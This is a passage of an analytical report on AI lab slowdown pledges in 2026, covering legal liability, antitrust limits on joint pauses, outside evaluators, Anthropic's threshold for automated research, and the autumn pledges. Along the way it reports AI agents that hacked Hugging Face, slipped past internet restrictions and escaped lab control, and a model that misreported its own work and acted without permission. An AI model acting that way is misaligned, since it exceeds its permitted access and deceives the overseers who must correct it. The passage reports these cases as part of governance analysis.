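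OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the framework ambiguous. Whoever is right, the lab wrote the rule, interpreted it as the model came out and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it is honest and follows the plan until it changes it.

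California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own policies. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

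In the unfair competition claim, California accuses OpenAI of misleading people, as the Florida Attorney General's Office does in the lawsuit announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A lab can avoid that kind of liability by promising less. The nuisance claim instead concerns the danger itself, and California wants a court order that would make OpenAI stop its risky testing. If California wins, it will have restrained a lab without needing any pledge. But the state has had trouble finding out what happened. In its complaint, it accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A rival has no subpoena power and would learn even less.

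### What a lab tells its investors

Anthropic sold more than $81 billion of stock in November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before the sale. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the offering price, so Anthropic's theoretical liability is tens of thousands of times SB 53's maximum fine.

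Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to be accurate when it told investors in that filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. But a rival should remember that faster research is also good news for prospective shareholders.

A lab could use this liability to support a pledge by stating in a filing that it intends to pause if its threshold is crossed. Investors could sue if the lab had already decided not to pause when it made the filing. But an honest change of mind a year later would not make the original statement false, and a lab that announced the change promptly would not have misled anyone.

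Investors can also recover only what they lost. Suppose an investor paid $83 for a share, and the price fell to $70 when the public learned that the lab had never meant to pause. The investor could claim $13. If the lab broke its pledge and the price rose to $95 because a better model was on the way, the investor would have no loss to claim. Securities law protects investors, who may welcome a breach, but doesn't compensate a competitor that relied on the promise.

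Courts are also reluctant to treat statements of principle as promises. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its published standards of conduct, and shareholders sued. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because it considered such a code aspirational. A pledge with a date and a number would be harder to dismiss as aspirational, which gives a lab's lawyers another reason to leave out such details.

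### Why a joint pause may be illegal

A contract between rivals would solve several of these problems, because the party that relied on the promise could enforce it. Antitrust law is the main obstacle. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning automatically and regardless of the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

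A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. If a court classified it that way, the labs could not defend themselves by showing that the models were dangerous.

They might not succeed under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the labs. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation before they knew whether a court would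 agree.

The antitrust risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most risk. Felstead finds separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

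Labs could reduce that risk by making each contract depend only on the lab's own test results. But each lab would then be promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did, which is the promise that Anthropic withdrew. Making each pause conditional on rivals pausing too would make labs willing to sign, but it would also make the contracts look like a pact. Felstead similarly argues that a pause needs duties to notify, inspections and penalties for leaving in order to work, but that these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

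Plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit receive three times their losses. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10% less. Together they would have lost $120 million and could recover $360 million, and any one of the labs could be liable for the full amount. The expected legal costs make a joint pause less valuable, as does an outside developer that keeps racing. A lab that is willing to pause if its rival does will therefore need more confidence in that rival before it pauses.

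### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on September 12. That day Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis replied in support. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees at several labs, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

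The plaintiffs object to rival labs agreeing among themselves on restraint, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI. The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The case depends on whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the plaintiffs. A cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely did so, and the Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation could be enough for a conspiracy even without a prior agreement. But the distributors had adopted specific terms, and support for going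 slower is much vaguer. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have also had to offer facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior.

No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. In a separate suit, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had insisted that OpenAI use only its cloud computing. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That dismissal is a poor guide to the slowdown case, because Microsoft's deal was with a customer, while the slowdown case alleges a pact among direct competitors.

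Even a weak lawsuit can make a pause less likely, because labs that fear one will avoid setting a joint starting date or inspecting each other. They will stick to general public statements, which rivals have little reason to believe.

### Waivers, guidance and legislation

Amodei had anticipated the problem in the September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between labs or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI could start giving others confidence in its work without waiting for an exemption or legislation.

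They may both be right, because they were talking about different activities. A lab can let in evaluators, publish its test results or delay its own model without anyone's permission, but it can't safely agree with a competitor that both will stop on March 1. Even the waiver Amodei requested might not cover that agreement, since he asked for protection for conversations, and a pause is an agreement to act.

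An antitrust exemption has little support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could use the privilege to stifle competition. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead, who doesn't want a general exemption either, suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

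Guidance would make a federal case less likely and might influence judges, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue for triple damages. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1984. Since then, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have had to pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case over it, and courts must apply the rule of reason. A comparable law for safety agreements would cut the subscribers' claim in the earlier example from $360 million to $120 million, and courts could still punish a cartel. Congress would have to pass a new law because the existing one was written for companies that work together rather than agree to stop work.

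Felstead prefers a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models cross specified thresholds, although he considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Labs that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and none of them could rewrite the thresholds, but a developer in China would still be free to continue.

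## Outside evaluators and who decides that a threshold is crossed

Even if a law required every developer to stop at the same threshold, somebody would have to decide when a model had crossed it. Under their safety policies, Anthropic and OpenAI each decide this for their own models. Either company can therefore avoid a pause, without cheating or rewriting its pledge, by finding that its model is still below the threshold.

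### How a lab can avoid its own trigger

A lab can avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed without lying, because tests of a model's abilities rarely give a clear result, and the staff who interpret them can choose another baseline or wait for more data. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, it relied on tests it had run itself and interpreted its own framework in the way that required fewer safeguards.

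In the earlier calculation, the lab kept its pledge because it would gain 1 from racing but lose an expected 1.6 by cheating secretly or 1.2 by openly rewriting the pledge. Now suppose the lab can also refuse to declare that its model has crossed the threshold. If outsiders have a one in five chance of showing that the refusal was unreasonable, and the lab would lose 2 if they did, its expected loss from refusing is only 0.4, so it races. If an outside evaluator decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, the lab can race only by cheating or rewriting the pledge, so it keeps the pledge.

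A rival also learns little from the silence of a lab that judges itself. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that the lab would announce a crossing only 40% of the time. If the lab announces nothing, the rival should still put the chance of a crossing at 37.5%. If an outside evaluator who would announce 90% of crossings were judging instead, the evaluator's silence would lower that chance to about 9%.

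Letting an outside evaluator decide whether a threshold has been crossed can help an honest lab too. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. An evaluator who loses nothing from a pause doesn't have that reason to hesitate.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed plan for an outside trigger at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed has five steps:

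1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
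4. The developer isolates the dangerous model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably with a third party overseeing the investigation.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which might be more demanding than the one that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how alike two models must be to count as similar. The second question matters a great deal to a rival, because a lab that can decide its own models are not similar to the one that failed regains at step three the discretion it gave up at step one.

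Under the scheme, developers could pause voluntarily in response to public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all hire the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, although they think the law should eventually require pauses. Each developer would let the auditor test its models, stop work if the auditor reported a failure at any participating lab, and resume only with the auditor's permission. Requiring permission matters because labs whose own models passed will want to restart first.

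Labs might still train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions private to make this harder. They also worry that a lab might trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold its competitors in place if it is ahead or to gain time to catch up if it is behind.

Critics doubt there would be only one auditor. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market, and a lab would prefer one that looked respectable but deferred to the lab's opinion. Suppose three auditors would fail a dangerous model 90%, 75% and 50% of the time. A lab that wants to race would hire the most lenient one, and the others would lose business unless they lowered their standards.

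Alaga and Schuett consider a version with several auditors, in which every lab must stop if any auditor reports that a model has failed. Lenient auditors would still miss dangerous models, and false alarms would become more common. If four auditors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, there is a 19% chance that at least one will stop every lab unnecessarily.

Research on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the critics. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.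 AI labs could similarly pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators to them. But checking the evaluators' work would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two competent evaluators may disagree about what a model can do.

### What evaluators can do at Anthropic and OpenAI

A shared auditor would have the power to observe a lab's work, report on it, declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and order a halt. A lab can grant some of these powers and withhold the others. If evaluators can only observe and report, the lab can publicly disagree with them and continue. If they can also declare that a threshold has been crossed but can't order a halt, the lab can still break or rewrite its pledge.

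Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Tests like these would also not reveal that a lab had secretly broken a pause, because the lab could keep the new model to itself.

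Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

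METR had weaker rights in an earlier engagement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, writing that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But as long as a lab has a veto, a rival who reads one favorable review can't tell whether the lab has suppressed several unfavorable ones.

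OpenAI named four outside assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

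| Evaluator | Can observe | Can report | Can declare a threshold crossed | Can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Its findings, after narrow redactions | No | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from one large training run, with test and monitoring records | Its findings, after redactions and possible delays | No | No |
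| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions and possible delays | No | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | Findings on released models only, after redactions and possible delays | No | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published | No | No |

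METR and the others can publish an opinion that a model has crossed a threshold, but neither lab has promised to accept it. OpenAI also hasn't asked any of the four to confirm that it has stopped a training run, which is what a rival would most want to know during a pause.

Transluce has the most direct connection to people who can stop OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can block a release. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee might learn of a danger that rivals would never hear about.

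The assessors can at least say what they were unable to see. Transluce will publish its requests for more access and OpenAI's answers to them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which say that OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A rival can therefore learn that OpenAI refused a request for access, but would have to guess whether the company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a problem.

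Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of that promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

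METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its work there, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. This removes one reason to be lenient, but both evaluators still depend on the labs for access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they can see more, and Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027. A lab that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, much as a factory in Gujarat could hire a different auditor.

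### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

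The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the dismissals could make staff more cautious either way. If five employees know about a secret training run, and each has an independent 30% chance of telling an evaluator, the evaluator has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If caution reduces each employee's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 41%. A lab that gains 1 from cheating and faces a penalty of 2 if caught would keep its pledge when the chance is 83% and break it when the chance is 41%.

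Apollo's agreement makes the rules clearer but leaves little room for a private warning. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. An employee who wanted to expose a broken pledge would probably not want the company to arrange the meeting, and might prefer to go to California's attorney general.

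### Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has already tested these arrangements. Under the RSP, Anthropic reaches the threshold if AI progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as it was earlier, plausibly because of automation. To apply this test, someone has to choose a measure of progress and an earlier period for comparison, then decide how much evidence of a doubling is enough.

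Anthropic said in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private report's indicators.

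Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but did not show rivals how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

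METR published its own estimate on November 5. Its staff had spent more than eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

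| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Whether these figures cross the threshold depends on who has the burden of proof and how strong the proof must be. The interval for Anthropic's own index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could not show with confidence that progress had not doubled, nor could anyone else show with confidence that it had. A rule based on the best estimate would give different answers for the index and for METR's overall judgment. A pledge that names an outside evaluator but no standard of proof therefore leaves much room for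 dispute about whether the threshold has been crossed.

The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it only to about 1.8, so a strict reader might say that automation had not doubled progress. That objection is harder to sustain under the RSP's looser wording, which requires only a plausible link to automation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

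METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to disclose this and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

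Anthropic was withholding the evidence from competitors in particular, so they have to trust METR's judgment. They have some reason to, since METR reached a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the public August report and was able to publish it. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its assessment is better evidence about the pace of research than about whether Anthropic could hide a training run.

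### The declaration of November 10

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote separately about her colleagues' findings. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared in its amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

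METR's assessment may have influenced Anthropic, but so may the company's lawyers, who had to make sure the prospectus was accurate. The timing alone is not enough to distinguish the two influences.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under Appendix A of the RSP, the company would have to delay only if it had good evidence that it was well ahead or that all its close rivals were careful. Otherwise it could continue, provided it explained in its Risk Reports why the benefits justified the danger. The policy that Anthropic replaced in February would have required it to put the required safeguards in place or pause.

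A rival should therefore be careful about what it infers when Anthropic honestly declares that it has crossed a threshold. Suppose the rival thinks Anthropic is equally likely to judge itself fairly or to evade its thresholds. If declaring a crossing has almost no consequences for the lab, a fair lab might declare a real one 95% of the time and an evasive lab 90%. Seeing the declaration would then raise the rival's confidence that Anthropic is fair from 50% to only 51%. If declaring meant a six-month pause, those chances might be 80% and 10%, and the same declaration would raise the rival's confidence to 89%.

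The rival also learned that Anthropic was moving faster than it had publicly said in August, which makes pausing alone more dangerous. In the two-lab game, if the faster pace lowered the payoff from pausing alone from −2 to −5, a reciprocating lab would need to be 86% confident that its rival would pause, instead of 75%. The news may also make a race between the labs look worse, which would lower the required confidence. But an evaluator who reports only how fast a lab is moving could easily make its rivals less willing to stop.

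METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle become the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. It is currently studying different questions at the two companies. Neither company has said that METR may tell the other when one of its models crosses a threshold, or that it would stop work if METR reported that the other's model had crossed one.

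## The slowdown pledges of September to November 2026

In autumn 2026, the heads of the biggest AI labs all said that progress should slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access. Much of this was talk, but both companies also gave something up. The table sorts the main steps by the kinds of sacrifice described earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff of several labs ask for tools to slow AI development | Cheap talk |
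| September 12 | Amodei proposes pacing, and three rivals agree | Cheap talk, apart from a promise to admit evaluators |
| September 12 | OpenAI postpones its share offering | Sunk cost of unknown size |
| September | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | Sunk cost |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sunk cost |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Cheap talk, with a small audience cost at most |
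| October and November | Anthropic, then OpenAI, admit evaluators | Instalment cost |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays its next training run by six weeks | Sunk cost |
| November 30 | Anthropic promises a 14-day wait before new models assist research | Cheap talk until Anthropic keeps it, then an instalment cost |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Cheap talk |

None of these steps bound a lab, because no lab accepted a penalty for returning to full speed. A rival therefore has to ask what the lab gave up by taking each step, and whether a lab that intended to race would have done the same.

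### The staff statement

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools the world would need if it ever chose to slow automated AI research, but they did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to.

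Signing required little, and people who would never want to use such tools could still support building them. But the signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so the list gives rivals some evidence of whether a lab's own staff would accept a pause. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A lab willing to pause if its rivals did would have the same preferences.

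John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. Each lab learns that the others see the problem and know that it sees the problem too. That can help labs coordinate if they already trust one another, but it can't show which of them would cheat.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

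He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. Current models give them plenty to study. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
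3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to on its own. Amodei called it the key to verifying any promise about pace, so it was a sensible place to start, but it did not require Anthropic to slow down.

He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and in November he said that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. By these figures, unless China slowed down too, American labs could usually gain a year at most, the minimum he hoped for.

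ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists, in order of difficulty, several agreements with China that Amodei suggested. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

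### Three endorsements and a dare

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward", although the details still needed work.

None of the three named a speed, a date or a condition, so nobody could later show that one of them had broken his word. They also had a reason to agree whether or not they meant to slow down. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause by law. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

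Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he also accepted that the shift towards safety would require some sacrifice. OpenAI named its assessors 65 days after Amodei's essay and 32 days after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, though it gave them narrower access than Altman had promised. This is the clearest case from the autumn of one lab following another's step.

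Late that night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that their calls to slow down were a "bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". In regulatory capture, an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

His test can't distinguish a reciprocating lab from an opportunistic one if the lab refuses the dare. In the two-lab game, a reciprocating lab gets −2 by pausing alone and 1 by racing, so it would refuse unless it expected its rival to follow. An opportunistic lab would refuse too. Acceptance would be more informative, provided the slowdown was long enough to hurt the lab.

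### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump wants people to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

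1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

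A company could build all four layers and still develop models as fast as it can. But the layers may make a later promise to slow down easier to check, because an outside auditor would already be in place. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the lawsuit over the September endorsements gives their lawyers a reason to keep the speed of development off the agenda.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A moral obligation can restrain a company if somebody will punish a breach. Trump wanted the labs to press ahead, so he would be unlikely to punish one for going too fast. The accord may have a little more force over audits. California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its testing, and a company that signed the accord and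 then skipped the audits could face a similar lawsuit.

Amodei and Sacks, both closely involved, interpreted the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows for later laws or regulations. On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

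### What OpenAI gave up

Altman said in an interview released on September 12 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He argued that it had too much safety work to do and would do that work better as a private company. He later said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Putting off the public offering is the easiest of OpenAI's sacrifices to verify, because anyone can see whether a company has listed its shares, but it has the weakest connection to the speed of research. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If it got the money, it could keep buying computing power without a public offering. OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. A prospectus would have had to describe its security failures, and buyers could have sued over any misleading statement. The company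 can revive the offering whenever it likes.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a more direct effect on its business. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had aimed to release the model in October and that it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking the user's permission before going ahead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

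OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model the day before its annual developer conference. The model would have helped it compete with Anthropic, so the decision probably did hurt the company. However, customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work or uses tools without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Outsiders mostly have to accept OpenAI's account of the tests. OpenAI could also keep working on its next model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

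OpenAI took a stronger measure in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after an AI agent found a gap in its restrictions on internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI said its new monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes. Training had not resumed by September 28, according to *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

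OpenAI had already paused frontier training at least once that year, in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

These halts show that both companies can stop a training run, which some people had doubted. They are weaker evidence of either company's intentions, since even a lab determined to race would want to fix a security flaw before continuing. A rival considering a joint pause needs to know whether a lab would stop before anything goes wrong.

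### Anthropic's six-week delay

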